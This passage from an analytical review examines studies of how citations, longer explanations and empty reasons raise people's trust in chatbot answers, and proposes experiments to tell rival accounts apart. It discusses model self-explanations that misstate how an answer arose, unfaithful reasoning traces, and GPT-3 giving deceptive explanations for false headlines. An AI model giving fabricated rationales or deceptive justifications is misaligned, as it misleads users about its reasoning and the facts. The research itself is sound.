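Answers with one or five citations were trusted significantly more than answers with none, and five did no better than one. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that the gain "held true even when the citations were random", but they do not report a direct comparison between all answers with random citations and all answers with none. Their regression gives +0.39 points for having citations and −0.27 for having random ones, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 for random citations over none. However, cited answers scored 0.41 points above uncited ones on average, which is more than the two regression figures can jointly produce. If random citations did lower trust by 0.27 points, the averages imply that they still gained about 0.26 over none. Neither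 estimate is clearly different from zero after accounting for each person having given ten ratings.

Answers with random citations scored 0.27 lower on trust, but this probably reflects chance differences between the two groups of people, or between the questions they asked. A random citation looked exactly like a valid one until someone moved the mouse over it, and people did this for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, about 10%. For the other 90%, both groups saw the same kind of screen, so the content of the links could not have directly changed their trust. The checked answers would have had to score nearly 3 points lower to pull the random group's average down by 0.27, but checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below cited answers in general. People disappointed by a citation could also have rated later answers lower, but Ding and colleagues found no significant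 drop in trust after a check.

If so, nearly the whole gain of about 0.4 points came from the mere presence of citation numbers after the answer, since few people checked the citations. The gain is small, about 0.17 standard deviations. If 30% of the variation in ratings came from lasting differences between people, its p-value would be about 0.02. People who saw citations also waited slightly longer for their answers while the website searched Google, and the pause itself may make an answer seem better researched.

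A citation number is a little less empty than "because I have to make copies", since it implies that a source exists and supports the answer. That was true of the valid citations and false of the random ones, which in this respect resemble Lai and Tan's random highlights.

### What happened when people checked

Ding and colleagues took their theory of trust from the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, does not watch the repair. On this theory, citations should raise trust because they make checking possible, and the people who check them should be the ones with doubts.

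Of the people who saw citations, 42% checked at least one, including 25% of those with one citation per answer and 58% of those with five. As the theory predicts, people who gave lower ratings checked more often. However, participants rated each answer after they had the chance to check it, so the data do not show whether doubt led people to check or what they found caused the doubt.

Answers with random citations that people checked were no more trusted than answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, p = 0.38). But people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check its citations, and they would have rated it low whatever they found. The ratings of answers without citations came from doubtful and trusting people alike. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether seeing the irrelevant address cancelled the benefit of having a citation. A fairer experiment would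 require a random half of the participants to open the link before rating the answer.

### Votes for answers with irrelevant sources

The questions on Ding and colleagues' website were real, but an experimenter supplied the citations. On Search Arena, a public website, two unnamed chatbots with web search answer the same question side by side, and the user votes for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes cast from March to May 2025.

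They used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts the winner from the difference. To study citations, they added a term for the difference in the number of citations:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + *β* × (citations in A − citations in B)

The model normalises the difference in citations, and *β* measures how strongly extra citations are associated with winning. For the total number of citations, *β* was 0.21.

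For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into individual claims and labelled each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient for the association with votes was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If A and B are otherwise equally strong, a coefficient of 0.27 means that A wins about 57% of the time when it has one extra unit of irrelevant citations. Contradicting citations had no significant association with votes.

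Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, so it does not establish that the content of citations has no effect. An answer that makes more claims will usually have more citations of every kind, and users preferred longer answers (*β* = 0.33), so some of the votes that seem to favour irrelevant citations may instead reflect a preference for length or thoroughness. The label "irrelevant" also covers sources on a neighbouring topic and claims that go slightly beyond what the source supports, and a reader might reasonably find some of these useful. Votes also record which of two answers a user preferred, which can differ from how much the user trusted either.

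The researchers treated citations as a possible source of bias, so they turned them off when they entered a search chatbot on a general chat website. There it won 143 votes and the same model without search won 156, which was not a significant difference. On Search Arena, where answers had citations, search chatbots beat the model without search by 126 votes to 90 (p = 0.009). This fits the idea that visible citations win votes, but users of the two websites also asked different kinds of questions, and search helps more with some kinds than with others.

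Using a language model to label the citations adds some uncertainty. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invented references, tested whether 13 models could identify the valid entries in a set of 100 bibliographic entries, half of them valid. The models could search the web, yet they averaged 38% correct, below the 50% expected from guessing. Deciding whether a reference is valid is a different task from comparing a page with a claim, so the labels in Search Arena may be much more accurate than this. The result matters more for readers who ask a second chatbot to check the first one's references. The best model in the test, ERNIE, caught all 50 invalid entries, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including 88% of the valid entries.

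### Longer explanations

People prefer longer answers, so length alone might reassure them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of models' explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

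For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, then prompted the model to explain that answer. In one experiment, with 179 people, they prompted for nine versions of each explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers. The answers were no more accurate, because the researchers had fixed each one before the model explained it.

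The extra words are not necessarily placebic, because a longer explanation can contain more arguments, and a reader may have grounds to find them convincing. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to pad a short explanation with sentences that repeat the question or the answer. Still, the finding supports the suspicion that length accounts for part of the content effect measured on the mathematics platform Wiski. Length does not always persuade, though, as the robot's long message in the simulated evacuation showed.

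Participants who read ordinary explanations also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions with a roughly even spread of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly, which was probably worse than participants expected of a well-known chatbot. The researchers narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy by matching the wording to the model's internal probability, so that an explanation opened with doubt when the probability was low. This also made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which longer explanations did not do.

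### Why a model's account of its own answer may be empty

Suppose a man asks a chatbot which of two phone plans to choose and mentions that his brother recommends plan B. The chatbot answers "plan B" because he mentioned his brother's recommendation. When the man asks why, the chatbot writes that plan B has a lower monthly fee.

The model produced that explanation as it produces any other text, by generating words that fit what came before. It could not consult any record of the computation behind its answer. A sensible reason for choosing plan B fits the conversation well, so the model is likely to write one. If the fee really is lower, the man has a good reason to choose plan B but a wrong idea of why the model recommended it.

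*Reasoning models* generate a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. There is more reason to think that a trace describes how the answer arose, since the answer depends on the text before it. But Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) argue in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that even a trace can be inaccurate. They cite research in which models were not always faithful to their own traces, and other research in which traces that made no sense to a reader still led to correct answers. Users of commercial chatbots may see even less of how an answer arose, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show them summaries instead of the full traces.

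Whether such an explanation is placebic depends on what the reader wants to learn. The sentence about the monthly fee gives the man an argument for plan B that he can check against the price list, but it does not truthfully describe how the model reached its answer. A self-explanation therefore works most like a placebo on someone who cannot check the argument and takes a fluent one as evidence that the model reasoned its way to the answer. Fluency makes this more likely, because a clumsy explanation would prompt doubts.

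Palod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manasi Sharma and co-workers that fits this argument. People who saw a single answer trusted it as much with an unfaithful explanation as with a faithful one.

### Judging answers to exam problems

Palod and colleagues then asked which kinds of explanation lead people to accept wrong answers. They wanted readers who could follow a technical argument but not solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

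The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only R1's answers. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw the answers with GPT-4o-mini's summary of that trace. The other two groups read texts by DeepSeek V3, which argued either that R1's answer was correct or both for and against it. V3 wrote these texts afterwards and had no part in producing the answers.

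The researchers define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The gap in the table is the difference between the first two columns of percentages, and the last column gives the share of explanations that people found helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer:

| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust | Found helpful |
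| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% | n/a |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% | 72.4% |

In their introduction, Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and arguments for the answer "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation. But in their figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answers. They attribute this to participants knowing too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. That is plausible, but it means the explanations did help.

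The table also does not support their conclusion that traces are persuasive without being informative, and that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. People who read it judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as people who read arguments for and against. Even among people who said they could not solve a problem, who should be the easiest to mislead, false trust was lowest with the trace (43.9%) and highest with no explanation (54.3%).

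There is also no good evidence that the explanations made people much better judges. Each acceptance figure is based on about 100 judgments by 25 people, so two groups must differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The increase in accepted right answers barely reaches that threshold for the trace and falls just short of it for the one-sided argument. The differences in accepted wrong answers are all well below it. The gap between accepted right and wrong answers was 15 points wider for the trace group than for the group with no explanation, with a standard error of about 10 points. The paper's main text uses the word "significantly" but reports no significance tests.

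False trust is also a poor measure for detecting a placebo. Suppose an empty explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 80% and of wrong answers from 54% to 74%. False trust would rise only from 47.3% to about 48%, because it depends on the proportion of right to wrong among the accepted answers and hardly on how many were accepted. The share of wrong answers accepted would rise by 20 points. On that measure, the one-sided argument did worst, as the researchers feared, but by less than 4 points.

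The helpfulness ratings give the best support for the idea that self-explanations can act as placebos. People most often felt they had learned how the AI reached its answer when they read the one-sided arguments, which another model wrote after the fact. They felt this least often when they read the traces, the only texts R1 generated before answering. The empty sentences in the nutrition app seemed to create a similar illusion.

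People also accepted answers more often when they found the reasoning trace helpful (87%, against 36% when they did not). Yet they judged answers correctly more often when they found the trace unhelpful (67% against 56%). However, people rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to call its reasoning helpful. The low ratings may therefore be a result of rejecting answers rather than a cause.

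No group saw an explanation without relevant content, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing a text from the effect of its content. A placebo could be a trace of the same length that restates the problem, names the relevant formulas and gives an answer without deriving it. The arguments are so technical that high school graduates might find it as convincing as the real trace, but this would need to be tested.

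### False reasons for false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied explanations that made definite but false claims, rather than explanations with no content. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), the AI explained the invented news that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" by saying that the organisation would launch a nationwide bus tour to publicise a campaign.

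The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. The feedback was wrong about half the time. One group saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and the other also saw an explanation by GPT-3. The researchers had generated several explanations for each headline, ranked them automatically and checked their facts and logic by hand, so participants saw a curated set.

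The published regression gives these average ratings after feedback:

| Headline | Label | Label alone | Label and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False | "False" | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | "True" | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | "True" | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | "False" | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Most of the effect came from the wrong label, which raised belief in false headlines by 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.0. Adding a false explanation moved belief another quarter of a point in the wrong direction in both cases. For false headlines, Danry and colleagues report an effect of 0.32 (p = 0.009), which includes the slight fall in belief when an honest explanation accompanied an honest label. When another 610 people judged trivia statements, false explanations had no significant effect beyond that of the wrong labels.

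Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and suggested that novelty or emotional content may be the reason. A simpler possible explanation is that people who already lean towards the correct answer can't shift their ratings much further when honest feedback confirms it, but can shift them a lot when deceptive feedback contradicts it.

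The finding most relevant to placebos concerns whether explanations were *logically valid*, which the researchers defined as meaning that an explanation's truth would guarantee that the label was correct. One explanation for a headline about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand was that the channel supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both could be true of a channel with no plans to expand, so the explanation looks invalid.

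Belief in false headlines with a wrong label was 0.35 points lower when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02). Some readers apparently noticed that the reason did not support the conclusion, and did not respond only to the form of the explanation. The difference was not significant for true headlines or for either kind of trivia statement.

One result at p = 0.02 among four comparisons is modest evidence. The experiment used 28 deceptive explanations of headlines. If about half concerned false headlines and about half of those were invalid, the comparison is between roughly seven valid and seven invalid explanations, attached to different headlines, and a few unusually implausible headlines could produce the difference. Danry and colleagues also write that they limited this analysis to ratings with explanations, but the results table lists 11,780 observations, the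 total for everyone who judged headlines. If the analysis did include people who saw only labels, the 0.35 does not measure what it is supposed to.

Danry and colleagues go further and conclude that invalid deceptive explanations do not affect belief in false headlines at all. The published coefficients are compatible with this, since the average belief rating is about 2.35 after an invalid explanation and 2.39 after the wrong label alone. Both are considerably higher than the 1.68 after an honest label, so on these figures the invalid explanation did not undo the wrong label's effect.

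An invalid argument makes specific claims that a reader can find false, irrelevant or odd, so it is not a placebo. The experiment had no version in which the AI system wrote only "This is true because the available evidence supports it", which gives the reader no argument to find fault with. The failure of invalid arguments therefore does not show that such a placebo would fail.

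## Why an empty explanation might raise trust

A line such as "This is true because the available evidence supports it" could raise a reader's trust, or appear to, in at least four ways. She may notice that there is a reason and read no further (the habit account). She may read it and decide that a system that offers reasons probably has some (the signal account). She may believe the line's claim that evidence supports the statement (the hidden-claim account). Or she may trust the system no more than before, and only appear to because a researcher asked her about the explanation (the questionnaire account).

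They predict different results. Take an invented cycling app that recommends the river path to people who cannot easily compare routes. The table lists four additions to the recommendation, and whether each account, taken alone, predicts that more people will then ride along the river:

| Addition | Habit | Signal | Hidden claim | Questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The river path appears in blue on your map" (no reason) | No | No | No | No |
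| "because this is the path the app selected" (circular reason) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "This is the best path for you" (claim without a reason) | No | No | Yes | No |
| A button for putting questions to the people who run the app | No | Yes | No | No |

The questionnaire column contains only "No" because that account is about what people say afterwards, not which way they ride. More than one account can be true. Most of the experiments so far compared an output with no explanation to the same output with a single empty text, so a positive result in any of them is consistent with several accounts.

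### People notice the reason and skip its content

The habit account applies the script theory of 1978 to software. On this account, people have learned that advice given with a reason is usually sound, so the word "because" is enough to gain their trust. This habit can be reasonable. A cyclist who studied every explanation in a route app would spend a lot of time to avoid an occasional poor route. She should start reading the explanations when a wrong choice would matter more, and empty ones should then stop raising her trust.

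Lukassen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the confidence of participants who read text from a language model. They suggest that readers take fluent text as a sign of credibility and grow more confident without checking its claims against the figures. The best evidence that people skip the content comes from the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues, because the website recorded what participants looked at. Participants rarely inspected a link, yet they trusted answers more when they had citations.

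*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* states the habit account almost in full, concluding that an explanation's quality doesn't affect satisfaction as long as the explanation appears relevant to the task. That condition requires some attention to content, though, since a person has to read at least part of a sentence to see that it is about chess.

The main difficulty is that a bad reason can do worse than none. Folkes found that selfish reasons got less compliance at the copier, and boxes around the grass made students rate an animal classifier lower. *Don’t Explain without Verifying Veracity* found the same pattern with a system's answers about what was happening in videos. People accepted the answers most often when the explanations were of high veracity, least often when they were of low veracity, and in between when there were none. Poor explanations apparently led people to reject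 even correct answers.

A defender of the habit account can reply that these participants were paying unusual attention, because the video study asked them in each trial whether the explanation had helped. But this reply could explain away any result that contradicts the account, unless researchers separately measure how closely participants read the explanations.

Genuine explanations don't reliably raise agreement either. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023) compared five kinds of explanation with a control group and found similar average agreement in all six groups. Agreement varied less among people who saw explanations, significantly so for two of the five kinds. If every explanation triggered the same habit of agreeing, the averages should have risen, unless the control group already agreed about as often as it ever would.

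A recall test would measure whether people read the reason the app gave. After choosing a route, they get a surprise question asking them to pick that reason from four options, so someone who read nothing would guess correctly a quarter of the time. The habit account predicts that people who fail the test followed the recommendation as often as people who pass. The comparison is imperfect because attentive people differ from inattentive ones in other ways, and some people read a sentence and then forget it.

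A better test would vary attention at random by warning half the participants that they will have to repeat the reason. If the habit account is right, the circular sentence should work only on people who were not warned. If the sentence raises the share of people who follow the advice by 10 percentage points without the warning and not at all with it, and about half follow the advice anyway, the experiment needs roughly 785 people in each of its four groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects.

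The habit is also supposed to be a response to reasons rather than to any text. Testing a text of the same length that gives no reason would show whether "because" matters or whether any extra material reassures people. The mismatched texts in the electricity study only partly test this. They controlled for the presence of prose, but each still gave reasons for a forecast, though from another week.

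Another experiment in that paper suggests that extra material can raise confidence even without a written explanation. The language-model readers judged the same forecasts with varying amounts of supporting figures. Their mean confidence was 3.33 out of 5 when they saw only the forecast and its inputs, 3.41 when they also saw what each input contributed, 3.50 when they saw the program's past error instead, and 3.81 when they saw both. Their accuracy rose from 36% to 42%, which could easily be chance. Adding a written explanation to all the figures raised confidence by only another 0.1. The figures were relevant to the task, so they were not placebos, and the readers were not people.

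### Giving a reason suggests that there are grounds

On the signal account, people read the explanation and notice that it is thin, but they learn something from the fact that someone offered it. The stranger who says "because I have to make copies" acknowledges that she owes the other person a reason. She also risks his replying that he has to make copies too, and a person with no grounds at all might prefer to say nothing.

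An empty explanation could be a reason to trust an app more if apps with good grounds for their recommendations display reasons more often than other apps. Suppose that half of all apps have good grounds, and that 80% of these display a reason, compared with 40% of the others. Of every 100 apps, 40 have good grounds and display a reason, and 20 display a reason without good grounds. An app that displays a reason therefore has a 67% chance (40 in 60) of having good grounds, compared with 50% for apps in general, regardless of the reason's content. The explanation is still placebic, because the user learns nothing about why the app chose the river path, only that the app is more likely to have good grounds for its recommendations.

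Sadeghi and colleagues expected something like this when they attached justifications to the answers of an assistant that guessed at random. They hypothesized that explanations for hard tasks make a system seem sophisticated and proficient even to people who cannot fully follow them. The justifications multiplied the odds that participants would give a higher rating by 2.7 for the statement "I trust the system" and by 2.0 for the statement that the system could do the rest of the labelling alone. The second result fits the signal account particularly well, because it concerns answers that the system had not yet given. But the justifications made specific claims, so the hidden-claim account can explain the ratings too.

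The signal should be stronger when people think the reason comes from a person. *In AI We Trust?* (Liu, 2021) had 491 people use a website that posed as an AI system for detecting fake news or assessing personality. Some read that it followed rules made by humans, and others that it had learned its rules from data. Each person got no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. Explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust overall, though by different mechanisms for the two kinds of system. According to Shymanski and colleagues, placebic explanations had these effects only when people thought the explanation came from a human. However, the website posed as an AI in every version, and the study varied who or what had made its rules.

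A similar result is reported for the moderation of online comments, where an empty explanation made people suspect less bias in a human moderator but not in an AI one. This makes sense if the signal account is right, because a person can have reasons for a decision and be held accountable for them. But the evidence that empty reasons fail for machines is not strong. If Liu's participants were spread evenly, about 82 people saw each kind of explanation for each kind of rule. A comparison between two groups of that size will usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

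This account is harder to apply to software. A developer writes the sentence once, with little effort, and the program displays it beside good and bad recommendations alike. If every app does this, the probability in the calculation falls back to 50%. Users also can't question the explanation as they could in a conversation. They may be applying a lesson from conversation that doesn't hold for software, but then the signal account looks much like the habit account.

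The electricity study is further evidence against it. Before each judgment, the language models saw five earlier forecasts, with or without written explanations, and then judged a new forecast that had none. If the explanations had made the forecasting program seem more capable, some of that impression should have carried over to the new forecast. Mean confidence was 3.57 in both conditions (p = 0.97). But the models also saw how each of the five forecasts had turned out, and a reader who knows a program's record has less need for other signs of its ability.

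The button in the table would separate this account from the others. One group would see only the recommendation, and another would also see a button for questioning the people who run the app. The button gives no reason for the route or information about its quality, but it shows that somebody is willing to answer. If more people in the second group take the river path, neither habit nor a hidden claim can explain the difference. The analysis has to include everyone in both groups, because people who press the button probably have more doubts. If button presses are as rare as citation checks were, the answers people receive cannot explain much of the difference. A third group could see a button for reporting a fault in the map, to test whether any button makes an app look well run.

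### The placebo contains a claim

Some supposedly empty explanations had some content. The clearest case is the nutrition app's promise of "the best result". The placebic sentence in the chess experiment called the move "the most advantageous", and the pension messages said that the recommended age "produces the most benefits". The random highlights on the hotel reviews came with a scale that ran up to "Most Important". Even "the algorithm calculated this" can be an appeal to authority if the reader thinks of algorithms as careful and neutral. On this account, people respond to what the explanations say, and researchers have mistaken this for an effect of simply being given an explanation.

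Unlike the others, this account predicts that a claim will have no effect on people who already know it. The pension experiment fits this prediction, because the placebic message only repeated the best age, which everybody had just seen, and had no detectable benefit. In the nutrition app, by contrast, only the groups with explanations learned that the salad gave the best result, and only they chose it.

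Each message in the simulated evacuation claimed more than the one before, so together they come close to a controlled test. The share of people who followed the robot rose with each message, from 22% after the bare request to 44% after "because I know the closest exit". A trend test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.007. Most of the evidence for a rise comes from the last message, which is informative and not a placebo. Across the other three messages, the rise could be due to chance (p about 0.23).

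Sadeghi and colleagues' data could provide another test. Their algorithm generated two kinds of justification. One cited a figure, for example that 86.36% of people with similar values also had a low risk of stroke. The other made a much weaker claim, for example that the system predicted rain because it would have predicted no rain if the listed wind and rain values had been different. This second example is close to circular, although it identifies the values that supposedly mattered.

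Each kind of justification accompanied six of the twelve cases, but the published analysis combines them. The hidden-claim account predicts that people switched to the assistant's answer more often after seeing the percentages, and the habit account predicts no difference. The two sets of cases also differed, because the algorithm used the weaker kind when fewer than 60% of similar cases supported the answer. Subtracting the switching rate of the group without justifications on each case would correct for much of this difference.

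This account cannot explain the copier study. "I have to make copies" makes no claim about quality and does not invoke anyone's authority, yet it seems to have raised compliance with small favours both in 1978 and in the direct replication. Students on the mathematics platform may also have taken more recommendations after reading "this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated", which contains no claim about the exercise. They already knew that a program was making the recommendations, so the word "algorithm" is hard to count as a claim. If naming the source were enough to make a claim, almost any sentence would contain one, and no result could count against the account.

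To separate claims from reasons, an experimenter can vary them independently. With an exercise recommender, the four versions might be:

| | No reason | Circular reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No claim | "Try this exercise." | "Try this exercise, because the app selected it." |
| Claim | "Try this exercise. It will help you most." | "Try this exercise. It will help you most, because the app selected it." |

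Comparing the two columns gives the effect of an empty reason, and comparing the two rows gives the effect of a claim. Everyone contributes to both comparisons, so about 785 people, or just under 200 for each version, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect in either one. Shymanski and colleagues note that their placebos mostly restated facts from the instructions, and that tautologies and off-topic statements are alternatives. An off-topic reason ("because the app also works offline") would make a useful fifth version, since it is phrased as a reason but makes no claim about the exercise and doesn't mention who selected it.

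### The questionnaire creates the difference

The no-explanation group in the nutrition app study had little choice but to give a low rating to "The explanations made the algorithm more understandable". According to the questionnaire account, the trust ratings have a similar problem. The no-explanation group learns from questions about explanations that something was missing, and may then rate the system lower on every other question. Participants who did see an explanation can use it to guess what the study is about, and polite ones may give higher ratings as a result.

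If this is right, the presence effect should appear more in ratings than in decisions. It should also shrink when the questions do not mention explanations. The nutrition app results partly fit the first prediction, because most people in the placebic group said they trusted the algorithm, but most of them still ignored the lunch it recommended.

Some researchers have already changed their questionnaires. In the pension experiment, Shymanski and colleagues did not ask the no-explanation group about the program or its explanations, reasoning that such questions would make no sense to people who had received none. The only questions they asked all three groups were about the practice section, and on those the placebic group had no significant advantage. Palod and colleagues asked only the groups that saw the AI's reasoning whether it had helped, but had everyone rate the neutral statement "I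 trust the AI system's outputs". Researchers cannot calculate a presence effect for questions they did not ask the no-explanation group.

The chess experiment does not fit this account well, because asking people about something they did not receive does not always lower their ratings. The no-explanation group also rated the program's explanatory power, and its ratings were not significantly lower than those of the other groups. Perhaps these people counted the recommended moves as a kind of explanation.

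The bigger difficulty for attributing the effect to the questionnaire is that explanations also change people's decisions. Both of Sadeghi and colleagues' groups answered the same two trust questions, neither of which mentioned explanations, and people could answer "don't know", as 22 did for one question and 14 for the other. Justifications still raised the trust ratings, and they also multiplied the odds of switching to the assistant's answer by 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.6). If half of the people would have switched without a justification, that corresponds to 69% with one. These explanations were misleading rather than empty, but they show that explanations can raise trust even when the questionnaire doesn't encourage higher ratings. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Pias and co-workers with explanations closer to empty, in which placebic explanations strongly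 increased agreement with an AI classifier compared with none.

Participants may also choose answers to please the experimenter. Someone who reads a justification and then has to keep or change her answer may guess which choice the researchers hope for. Sadeghi and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants that they were helping to label a dataset. The people in the copier study did not know they were in an experiment, which is the best reason to doubt that the effect of empty explanations comes entirely from how it is measured.

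Randomly varying the questions would directly test the questionnaire account. Half of each group would answer questions that mention explanations, and the other half would answer only general ones, such as whether they would use the app again. If that account is right, the presence effect on trust should appear in the first half and be small or absent in the second. A company could also run a test without a questionnaire. If the cycling app showed "because this is the path the app selected" to a random half of its users for a month and recorded the routes they rode, any difference between the halves would have to come from the sentence.
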